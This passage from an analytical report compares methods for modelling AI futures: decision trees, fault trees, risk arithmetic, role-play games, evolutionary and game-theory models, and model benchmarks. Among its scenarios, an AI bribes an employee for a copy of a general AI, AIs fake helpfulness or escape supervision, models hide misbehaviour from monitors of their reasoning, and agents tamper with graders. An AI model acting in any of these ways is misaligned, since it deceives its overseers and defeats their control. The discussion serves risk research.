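| 4. Is it benevolent toward life on Earth? | Go to 5 | Disaster for humanity |
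| 5. Does it try to reduce suffering by reducing life? | Go to 6 | A protector god looks after life |
| 6. Does it take on the role of life's saviour? | AI continues without humans | All life ends, including AI |
| 7. Can people control every other threat to their survival? | The status quo continues | Disaster for humanity |

The first three questions are about what people can do, and questions 4 to 6 are about what the AI chooses. Question 7 covers other dangers, such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. The status quo is also the starting point, so people who survive these other dangers return to question 1. A single pass through the questions has ten possible paths but leads to only five worlds, because three paths end in the status quo and four in disaster.

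The loop lets the chart represent control that lasts for a while and then fails. A "yes" to question 3 holds only as long as people keep control, so a superintelligence could still escape after fifty years. Until then, the chart classes the world as the status quo, together with worlds that have no superintelligence. But a company that owned an obedient superintelligence would probably change the status quo before long.

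Two of the three worlds that follow from a benevolent AI have no humans in them. They are based on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of benevolent artificial anti-natalism, in which an AI decides that life inevitably involves suffering and that the kindest policy is to prevent births, so people die out gently. The AI then either stays just active enough to keep suffering down or ends itself, because it also counts as a form of life. An AI in the four-variable example could likewise end humanity because it values human interests.

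The study counts the protector god and the status quo as the two relatively desirable worlds, but concedes that the protector god scenario could develop into Tegmark's benevolent dictator or even his zookeeper. A single end point therefore includes worlds that most people would rank very differently.

An argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth gives some support to the idea that an AI would be benevolent. He argues that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and the ability to act, and so claims a right to them. Because this claim rests only on being an agent, consistency requires them to respect other agents' freedom too. The weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. An AI could take the electricity it needs without claiming a right to it, and then the argument would not require it to respect anyone else's freedom.

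The whole chart depends on the premise that AI societies will be able to do everything they need to survive, including maintaining their hardware, and will live peacefully without people. The study predicts that AIs will need human help for decades or more, because people run the chip factories and obtain the raw materials, but it treats this as a temporary weakness. The chart has no branch for permanent dependence on people or for conflict among AIs. If the dependence were permanent, an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep some people alive even if it cared nothing for them. If the AIs were not peaceful, they might destroy each other soon after destroying humanity.

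### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a smaller tree to sort omnicides, which are events that kill all or almost all humans. They wrote the paper for policy debates in which people hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" The tree first divides omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill, then divides the intended ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individual people or an AI. This gives five classes, each illustrated with a story.

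In the unintentional case, people befriend their household robots, and more and more places give robots legal rights. Robots soon outnumber humans among workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so they replace farms, and most people starve.

In the story about states, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they have less to lose from war. They hand their defence over to drones with programmed red lines. Crossing one line triggers an automatic attack that crosses a more serious line on the other side, and the machines keep fighting while the populations die.

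In the next story, about institutions, robotics companies are at war with governments. One desperate company releases lethal pathogens and tries to use its private vaccine to bargain, but fails. In the story about individuals, terrorists use a commercial world simulator to practise killing everybody until they have fixed the flaws in their plan.

In the last story, society lets narrow AIs operate freely but restricts more general ones. A social media AI has developed a desire to survive because it was trained to imitate people. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who hands over a copy of a general AI. The two systems take over the internet and win a war with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors entertained until robots can run the economy without people. Then the AIs harvest the biosphere, including the survivors, for building materials and fuel.

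Some events could belong to more than one class, since an army and its AI might both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman make the classes exclusive by putting each event in the first one that fits. AI comes last, so its class contains only cases in which no human shares the intention. Counting scenarios by class would therefore underestimate how often an AI intended to kill.

The tree also divides cases differently from the disposition variable in the four-variable example. The AIs that harvest people for fuel are indifferent, since they want materials and not suffering, but they kill intentionally. An equally indifferent AI that covered all the farmland with solar panels might belong in the unintentional class. The tree's division is useful for deciding whom to restrain, but less useful for working out what an AI wants.

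The five classes cover every omnicide, but not every way humanity could end. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. This excludes both gentle extinctions in the flowchart, and Tegmark's descendants outcome if the last generation has no children.

### Working backward from a catastrophe

Safety engineers at nuclear power plants use fault trees, which start with an accident, called the top event. The engineers ask what would have to go wrong for it to happen, then ask the same about each of those failures. An AND gate means that everything below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one item is enough. Items under an OR gate can also occur together, so a fault tree does not sort futures into exclusive groups. It covers only the ways to reach the top event.

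Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree called ASI-PATH. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that arose through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates a more capable AI, which creates a still more capable one. An AND gate joins two requirements. The superintelligence must have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and its actions must be unsafe. These lead to six conditions, all of which must hold:

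- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People create a seed AI, which is the one that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Most of the branches below these conditions are alternatives. People might create a seed AI by copying a whole human brain in software, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running it. They might instead use a new design, such as a general AI, a specialist in AI research or a system based partly on the brain. The takeoff might be fast or slow, and in either case it might come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The superintelligence might not be contained, or it might escape containment.

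Barrett and Baum describe containment in two incompatible ways. They first write that it fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the superintelligence. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance that containment fails would be 75 percent with "or" and 25 percent with "and". "And" makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained has not gained an advantage over anybody. On that reading, the tree's seven kinds of seed AI, six kinds of takeoff and two failures of containment combine into 84 ways to reach an uncontained superintelligence, including catch-all branches such as "other seed AI".

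The part about goals is less certain. Some researchers want a mathematical proof before launch that the safety measures are correct. Others would rather train the AI toward safe goals while it improves itself, which works only if takeoff is slow. Either approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory or implementation is wrong, or an adversary interferes. The paperclip AI would be a failure of theory if its developers correctly implemented a goal they wrongly thought was safe.

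Barrett and Baum also don't know how the safety measures combine, so they drew two gates labelled "AND/OR?". One covers four kinds of measures that developers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. If any one of these is sufficient, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, which has about a 6 percent chance if each has an independent 50 percent chance of failure. If all four are necessary, one failure is enough to make the AI unsafe, and the chance rises to about 94 percent. Finding out which gate is right could matter more than improving the estimates for the individual measures.

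They assign no probabilities because they consider many of the values highly uncertain. The tree still shows where an intervention could help. For example, review boards could stop a risky project before it creates a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a slow takeoff, but not a fast one.

In their analysis, Barrett and Baum do not count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself. They say that this assumption is contestable and that they are not advocating it. A world run by Tegmark's benevolent dictator would therefore not trigger the top event, although someone who cares most about human self-government could reasonably call it a disaster.

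### Ten steps or ten routes

Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Suppose instead that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, and each has a probability of 0.05. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the risk is about 0.40. That is almost four times the risk in the first case, even though each route is much less likely than each step.

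EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. Its example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's, in which six conditions must all hold before power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage in several ways. Someone might invent an algorithm that suddenly makes good use of hardware that is already plentiful. AIs might design faster and faster hardware, or more and more intelligent successors. Or people might gradually hand over most of society's functions because machines do the work more cheaply. Blocking one of these routes would leave the others open. Sotala is answering critics of AI risk, who often say that it depends on a long series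 of events in which an AI has to escape, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anybody notices.

People who treat catastrophe as a long conjunction of steps need to show that every step is necessary, and escape may not be. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why developers might release an AI voluntarily, including competition, crime, ethical beliefs, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. A confined AI could even run a company if its advice had never been wrong and nobody dared to go against it. A chain that requires the AI to escape leaves out these cases and so underestimates the risk.

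They also need to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If ten steps each have an overall probability of 0.8 but always happen together, the probability of all ten is 0.8, whereas multiplying the overall probabilities would give 0.11. Preparation can also raise the probability that every step succeeds. If Critch and Tsimerman's terrorists rehearsed until each of ten steps had a probability of 0.98, their plan would work about 82 percent of the time.

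Those who consider catastrophe disjunctive need to show that the routes to it are separate. Sotala says that his routes are not mutually exclusive and that one can contribute to another. If ten routes each have a probability of 0.05, the total risk is 0.40 if they are independent, 0.05 if they always occur together, and 0.50 if no two can occur together.

They also need to show that each route ends in catastrophe. Sotala's four routes lead to an AI with a decisive advantage, but such an AI might still value people. If there were a 0.40 chance that some AI gained complete power and a 0.5 chance that it would then destroy humanity, the risk would be 0.20. ASI-PATH has the same structure, with many alternatives inside a few requirements that must all hold. The two sides can therefore both be right about different parts of the tree.

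Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival requires many things to go right. The world has to leave enough time for a safe project, researchers have to solve the technical problems before they become lethal, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and avoid leaks. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. If survival required ten things to go right, each with a probability of 0.8 given the others before it, the chance of survival would be about 0.11 and the chance of ruin about 0.89. If ruin instead required ten things to go wrong, with the same probabilities, the chance of ruin would be about 0.11.

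Soares concedes that his requirements are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. Survival is therefore more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. The commenter titotal objects that the argument also relies on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would be sure to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger replies that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human skill at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, a rogue AI would have to win in a world with unknown rules and without millions of practice games.

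In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask people who expect humanity to survive AI to explain how. They describe four ways this could happen: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

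Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that 50 percent is too high a chance of success for the last safeguard, oversight. People would probably use AI to monitor AI, which works only if the monitoring AI has safe goals. If attempts to give AIs such goals have already failed, some of the best methods of oversight have failed too. If half of the methods depend on safe AI, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the overall risk rises to about 9.4 percent. If a third of the methods depend on safe AI and another third on a successful ban, the risk is about 10.4 percent. Grossi calculates these figures by giving equal probability to possibilities that nobody can tell apart, and acknowledges that this principle is controversial.

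The list of four may also be incomplete, and an "other" branch would make it exhaustive only by including things nobody has thought of. Grossi points out that no one knows what probability to give this branch. The final number therefore depends on how many unknown safeguards the analyst imagines. Adding one safeguard with a 50 percent chance of failing lowers the risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, while adding four of them lowers it to about 0.4 percent.

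### Feedback, changing goals and several AIs

A failed attempt and no attempt fall on the same branch of a tree unless the tree includes a question about the attempt. In Grossi's scenario, an accident frightens people into restricting AI research. The research loses its funding and stops, leaving human methods of oversight out of date, but a powerful AI still emerges, mostly by improving itself. The AI may also learn from the historical record that people tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that they are a threat. The failed ban has made both oversight and friendly goals less likely, but a tree that records only "no ban" gives the same probabilities as if research had continued.

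Each extra question about the past adds more branches, and feedback keeps producing new questions. For example, fear leads to restrictions, which affect what AIs do, which affects how afraid people are. The flowchart's loop does not solve this, because each pass repeats the same questions and keeps no record of earlier answers. Mathematical models that update every quantity at each step are better suited to this feedback.

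Trees also tend to treat an AI's disposition as permanent. The flowchart has only one branch for whether the AI is benevolent, although the study that presents it predicts that AIs will override the human-centred ethics people give them. An AI might value human interests for thirty years, then become indifferent after redesigning itself. A tree could branch on disposition every decade, but with three possible dispositions, five decades would produce 3⁵, or 243, possible histories of a single AI.

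The question "Is it benevolent?" has no single answer for a group of AIs if one is benevolent and another is not. Three AIs with three possible dispositions each make 27 combinations. Their choices also depend on one another. Sotala describes AIs that might act against humanity early because they expect a rival to act first. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have a 60 percent chance in a year, but there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will take over in the meantime. If it waits, its chance is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent, so it has a better chance if it attacks now.

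In one of Sotala's scenarios, "The wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason this way. Most of them expect to lose, and people eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic damage. In a tree that branches on whether any AI can take over the world, this future would fall under "no", which might be treated as the safe branch.

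## Role play, mathematical models and tests on present AI systems

In a list, grid or tree, the writer decides how the AI behaves. With other methods, the writer does not know the result in advance. People can play rival governments and react to one another's moves, and researchers can use a mathematical model to work out which behaviour is advantageous under given conditions, or put a dilemma to an existing AI system.

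### Intelligence Rising

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about where AI may lead. Novels and films are plentiful, but they have to entertain, so they favour extremes and tend to give the AI a robot body. Surveys show what experts believe but not why. In a role play, people with different knowledge can work out a future together, although the result depends heavily on who takes part and how skilled the facilitator is. Avin saw an unmet need for realistic games about AI and helped to develop one, Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) presented the game as a way to teach, find critical decisions and expose gaps in research.

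Two teams play states, typically the US and China, and two play technology companies. A turn goes like this:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI technologies to research.
2. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. They may keep some moves secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens when the moves meet. This depends partly on each team's budget and on its scores for hard, soft and cyber power (roughly force, influence and hacking).
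4. The facilitator tells the players what they would know about the results, and the next turn begins.

The American team might offer a treaty in the same turn that the Chinese team secretly steals a company's newest model. If both moves succeed, the Americans may spend several turns keeping a treaty that no longer protects them.

A role-play session produces a story and, ideally, players who better understand the pressures involved. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns in 43 games totalling almost 200 hours. In these games, companies usually stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams split into national blocs and stole from each other. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and the losers of a race often used military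 force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

These patterns come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they warn that they may have steered the stories. The game also starts in race-like conditions, so it is not surprising that the players raced. The companies' double talk about safety is more interesting because the players seem to have come up with it themselves.

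No team plays the AI. When a team builds a very advanced system, the facilitator decides how safe it is. The teams therefore determine how humans behave in the game, but one person still chooses the AI's disposition. In the four-variable example, the 43 games give some reason to include scenarios with many AIs, but they provide no information about whether those AIs would value people.

A Canadian exercise, run as a scenario workshop rather than a role play, gave its participants even less influence over the AI. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives for a day. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants received background material on possible futures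 in advance and discussed the implications, partly in breakout groups.

The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 from three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the front. In two of them AI stays below human level in general ability. The other three have superintelligence. It is controllable in "Hypercompetition", where several developers have it, and in "Hyperpower", where only one does, but it is uncontrollable in "Rogue ASI". This last scenario is labelled "existential risk to humanity", so the set has no place for a superintelligence that people cannot control but that treats them well. Tegmark's protector god would have to be classed as "rogue". That may be a sensible choice for security officials, but it assumes an answer to how an uncontrollable superintelligence would treat people before anyone has discussed the question.

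### Can a person play a superintelligence?

Intelligence Rising could add a team for the AI. Its player could easily adopt the AI's goal and keep it secret, but could not think of plans beyond human ability. A general who plays an enemy general does not have this problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American players had trouble even switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

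A facilitator could compensate to some extent by letting the AI's player see every secret move, or by giving that player an hour to plan while the others get five minutes. If the player announces that the AI has persuaded a general to hand over a missile base, the facilitator could also rule that it worked, but the outcome would then mostly reflect the facilitator's belief about how persuasive a superintelligence is. Players also bring human motives. If another team betrays the AI's player in the second turn, that player may want revenge in the fifth, whatever the AI's goal is supposed to be.

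Such a game would still be useful for studying the people around the AI. Suppose the AI's player secretly draws one of the three dispositions in the four-variable example, and the other teams have six turns in which they can shut the AI down. After enough sessions, the organisers would know how often people destroyed a friendly AI and how often they trusted a hostile one. A real superintelligence would probably deceive people better than the player did, so misplaced trust could be more common than in the game.

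### Attack, peace and contracts

A mathematical model needs only an assumption about what each side gains from each action, so nobody has to think like a superintelligence. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use such a model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In the model, humans and AIs with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. Humans attack by switching the AIs off or changing their goals, and AIs attack by disabling or killing people.

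Only the order of the payoffs matters for the basic result, so any numbers in the right order can illustrate it. In this table, the humans' payoff comes first:

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs are peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving them alone, because an attack removes a possible threat and a competitor for resources. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Yet both sides would prefer mutual peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it does not require either side to hate the other.

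A promise of peace would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and go to court. A court can enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a drug in exchange for computing time. Many such contracts would make peace more valuable, because a war would end them all.

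Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful. Mutual peace is then worth 5 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4, so mutual peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Each side should therefore keep the peace only if it thinks the other has less than a 50 percent chance of attacking. Contracts make trust worthwhile but don't guarantee it, though years of small deals could help to build it.

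The argument depends on how much an AI would gain by attacking. If a superintelligence could defeat humanity with little loss to itself and gained 9 by doing so, trade worth 2 would not stop it. Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants to buy. The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests they could sell their work: even an AI that does everything better than humans can gain by leaving them the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. But the principle does not explain why the AI would leave them land and energy that it could use more productively itself. The case for contracts is therefore strongest while humans and AIs can still hurt each other.

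The game also treats humanity as one player and the AIs as another, but in practice one frightened government could attack while everybody else was trading.

### Helpfulness as insurance

The AIs in that game choose their actions by working out what they would gain. Lo and Zhao (2026) do not need this assumption in their November draft of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They ask when behaviour that benefits humans would spread among AIs through natural selection, even if no AI intended it to.

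The model divides AIs into lineages, such as all the copies of a family of models. Each copy either helps humans (the aligned action) or puts all its resources into making more copies (the self-directed action). Each generation of a lineage passes on its probability of taking the aligned action to the next through training and design. Helping uses a fraction of the resources that would otherwise go to making new copies. A lineage that helps therefore grows more slowly in normal times, and selection should eliminate it unless it gets a benefit that its competitors do not.

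An AI that has helped people can get help from them after a disaster. Copies of one model share software and hardware, so a single failure can hit all of them. If people then prefer to restore the copies that have been helpful, a record of helpfulness works like insurance. Lo and Zhao call this targeted reciprocation.

In one of their examples, a failure occurs in 5 percent of generations, helping costs 10 percent of a copy's resources, and people restore only helpful copies. The population of each lineage is multiplied by these factors:

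| Share of copies that help | Normal generation | Generation with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Over twenty generations with one failure, the selfish lineage dies out. The fully helpful one grows by a factor of 1.8¹⁹, or about 71,000. The mixed one grows the most, by a factor of 1.9¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 99,000, because it survives the failure and gives up less growth in the other generations than the fully helpful one does.

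When people offer restoration but no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a failure, c is the cost of helping, s is how accurately people direct their help, and k is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. Accuracy has to be above 50 percent for the formula to apply, a negative result counts as zero, and a result above 1 counts as 1. In the example, p/c is 0.05/0.10, so half of the copies help when people target perfectly (s = 1) and the AI cannot restore itself (k = 0). If accuracy falls to 90 percent, the share falls to 38 percent. If the AI can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, only 14 percent of copies help. Once k reaches about 0.53, selection favours no help at all, however well people target. People could avoid this by rewarding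 helpful copies in normal times too. If the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours a fully helpful lineage.

The conditions that make helpfulness advantageous to AIs can also disappear. A lineage may gain more from investing in its own repairs than from earning human help, in which case its helpfulness drops abruptly to zero. Or the AI population may grow so large that human help, spread over all the copies, makes little difference to any of them. People may also stop targeting their help. Checking which AIs deserve it takes effort, while everyone enjoys the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, natural selection among humans eliminates the people who do the checking.

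### When some help is not enough

An AI population may help people to some extent and still drive them to extinction. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity raises the human population's growth rate, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects become stronger as AIs outnumber people. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, more than half of the AIs' activity must be helpful for people to survive in the long run. A share of 14 percent would be far too low, and humanity would die out if the AI population could also outgrow it without human help.

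Under the model's assumptions, an AI that cannot restore itself is less dangerous and cannot reduce the human population to zero. As the human population falls, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population and the AI's harmful influence shrinks until the human population recovers.

The outcome can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, people's ability to restore AIs grew with the human population, so more people meant more helpful AIs, which meant more people. But the AI population was also growing, and the harm from its insufficient helpfulness increased every year. In one of two simulations that started from the same state, five AI failures in the first human generation held the AIs back long enough for helpfulness to reach the required level. In the other, there was only one failure, and people died out. Humans won the race between these two trends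 within ten generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulated sequences. Early AI failures can therefore save humanity in this model, although a fault tree would probably count every AI failure as harmful.

Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people limit the copying of AIs that they judge to be selfish. This penalty can be too strong, because people sometimes penalize a helpful AI by mistake, while an AI that spends resources on faking helpfulness or escaping supervision avoids the penalty. In one example, people make mistakes 10 percent of the time, and helping uses 10 percent of an AI's resources, faking it 15 percent and escaping 20 percent. Helpful AIs then do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a selfish AI's copies. Below that range selfish AIs do better, and above it AIs that fake helpfulness do.

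Even successful control may have no lasting effect. Suppose control ends, people restore AIs without regard to their behaviour, helpful AIs leave 5 percent fewer descendants than selfish ones in each generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Within that human generation, the helpful lineages would shrink to about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) of their former size relative to the selfish ones.

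Much of this assumes that the copies in a lineage act independently. If they all did the same thing, the lineage could not insure itself by having some copies help, and selection would normally favour one pure behaviour. An AI that runs as a million copies with a single plan might therefore always help people or never help them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this limit and several others. In most of their analysis of how the two populations change together, AI behaviour adapts immediately, although real selection could take many human generations. They assume the effects on human growth and do not derive them from an economy. The AIs in the model do not anticipate selection or manipulate the institutions that judge them. The numbers are hard to estimate, so Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also disclose that AI systems derived some of the mathematics,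 which Lo and Zhao reviewed.

The model's measure of success is also crude. It is based on the number of people, regardless of how they live, so a growing population in Tegmark's zoo would count as coexistence. The model also leaves out the AI's disposition toward people. An AI that is indifferent to people may help them in half of its actions because its ancestors survived by doing so, then stop when it no longer needs repairs. A scenario in which an AI behaves well because it depends on people should therefore explain what happens when that dependence ends.

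Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In it, humans and AIs exchange benefits in physical, psychological and social life, and governance restrains conflict between them. In the simulations, moderate governance leads to stable coexistence, too little can let one side dominate, and too much can suppress development. But the model includes governance as a stabilising force from the start, so the stability depends on whether anyone would keep paying for it, which is Lo and Zhao's question and is harder to answer.

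### What language models say about fictional dilemmas

Researchers can also question existing AI systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) bases its questions on decisions by fictional machines. A language model recalled key moments from 824 films, television series, novels and science books and turned them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. In one question, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer has killed one astronaut, and another asks to come back aboard. The computer's options include opening the door and explaining itself, refusing and ending the conversation, and inventing a malfunction.

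Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable. They agreed completely on 189 answers, which became the main test. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the same answers, either without guidance or with one of 182 sets of written rules, which they call constitutions. They also tried a hostile prompt that told the model to swap good and bad. The results include these rates of agreement with the human judges:

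| Source of the decision | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The machine in the original story | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that current models are far better aligned with human values than the machines of science fiction. This is a low standard, since science fiction tends to depict machines that behave badly. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their comparison of the model with and without rules. With rules, Gemini had to judge whether an answer violated them, which is usually easier than judging whether it is desirable.

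The highest score may be partly due to luck. If all 182 sets of rules had a true agreement rate of 91 percent and their errors were independent, the best of them would probably score about 96 percent on 189 answers. The improvement under the hostile prompt is too large for luck to explain, but the rules that produced it are about 300,000 characters long, and hardly anyone could check them all for mistakes.

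Sermanet and colleagues go further and suggest that their data challenge Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Gemini rejected turning people into paperclips, and their manual attempts to persuade it failed. They infer that an AI with broad intelligence would also have the common sense to see that its makers never wanted this. It probably would, but the orthogonality thesis is about whether an AI would want to make good decisions, and their test measures whether it can recognise them. Dung's professor of moral philosophy also knows which answers are right, but is not moved to act on them.

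Gemini's answers are weak evidence about a later, more powerful system for other reasons too. Gemini gave up nothing by rejecting the paperclips, whereas a superintelligence that controlled the factories might gain a great deal by choosing them. Many of the plots are famous, so a model may have learned which answer people expect, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A later system will also have had different training and may have goals that its developers did not intend. The result with the hostile prompt is also a warning, because one instruction cut agreement from 79.4 to 23.3 percent, so without rules the model's judgements depended heavily on who was giving the orders.

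Evidence of how AI systems behave is more useful than evidence of their opinions. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many AI agents tried to fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Both cases resemble the faked helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model, and a questionnaire about the paperclip story would not have revealed either of them.

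A test could also address the four variables more directly. Researchers could let an AI run a simulated power grid over many trials and, in half of them, tell the AI that the engineers can no longer switch it off. If it treated the simulated customers worse in those trials, its good behaviour in the others would have depended partly on human power. If it treated them equally well in both sets of trials, it might value their interests, or it might have recognised the simulation.

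## Testing whether a scenario holds together

A scenario that draws on role plays, models or tests on existing AIs may still not hold together. Its parts may contradict each other, as when an AI with no connection to the outside world runs the banks. Or the parts may be compatible, but one may create pressure to change another. For example, a company could keep its superintelligence offline for safety while its rivals connect theirs and win over its customers, but it would soon be under heavy pressure to connect its own. A scenario may also describe a state that makes sense on any particular day but cannot last. If an AI uses 1 percent of the world's land and doubles its share every ten years, people have plenty of room at first but none after about 66 years.

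A scenario that contains a contradiction fails unless the writer changes one of the parts. Pressure and decay need an explanation, such as a law that forbids the rival companies from connecting their AIs, or a reason for the AI to stop growing.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

Cross-consistency assessment, which judges values two at a time, misses any contradiction that needs three. Consider these statements:

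- The AI obeys every order from its owner.
- Yesterday the owner ordered it to shut down for good.
- The AI is running today.

A story can include any two of these statements but not all three: the AI is obedient, it received an order to stop, and it is running today. An obedient AI that received the order would be off today, an obedient AI could still be running if nobody told it to stop, and an AI that received the order could still be running if it disobeyed. The Centre for Future Generations' rule on national leads also involved three values.

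A team could judge every group of three values, but this takes much longer. Ritchey's example with seven dimensions has ten times as many triples as pairs, and the team would still miss contradictions among four values. It is more practical to write down the three-way rules that people happen to notice and to read the final few scenarios carefully.

### Cross-impact balances

A pairwise check also treats two values that barely fit together in the same way as two that strongly support each other. The method of cross-impact balances (CIB) makes use of this difference. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the mathematics of the method, which he developed in 2001 and described in detail in 2006. Earlier cross-impact methods, beginning with one by Gordon and Hayward in 1968, drew criticism for basing complex calculations on expert judgement. CIB needs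 only addition and comparison:

1. Experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every value of the other dimensions. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and 0 means no direct influence.
2. For a given configuration, an analyst adds up the scores that its chosen values give to each value of each dimension, including the values it did not choose.
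3. The configuration is consistent if, in every dimension, no unchosen value has a higher total than the chosen one. Ties are acceptable.

In symbols, a configuration z is consistent if

Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → l)

for every dimension j and every value l that j could take. Here zᵢ is the value chosen in dimension i, and C is the score for the effect of one value on another.

The scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or an analyst's own estimates, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. They cover only direct effects, because indirect ones emerge from the sums. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people, some of whom influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 (3⁵) combinations. Only two are consistent, one in which everybody is indifferent and one in which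 Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

### The four variables with invented scores

The table below applies the method to the four-variable example. Each row shows how one value affects the values in the columns. The scores are illustrative, and another author could reasonably choose different ones.

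| Effect of | Humans can stop it | Humans cannot stop it | Values people | Indifferent | Hostile | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
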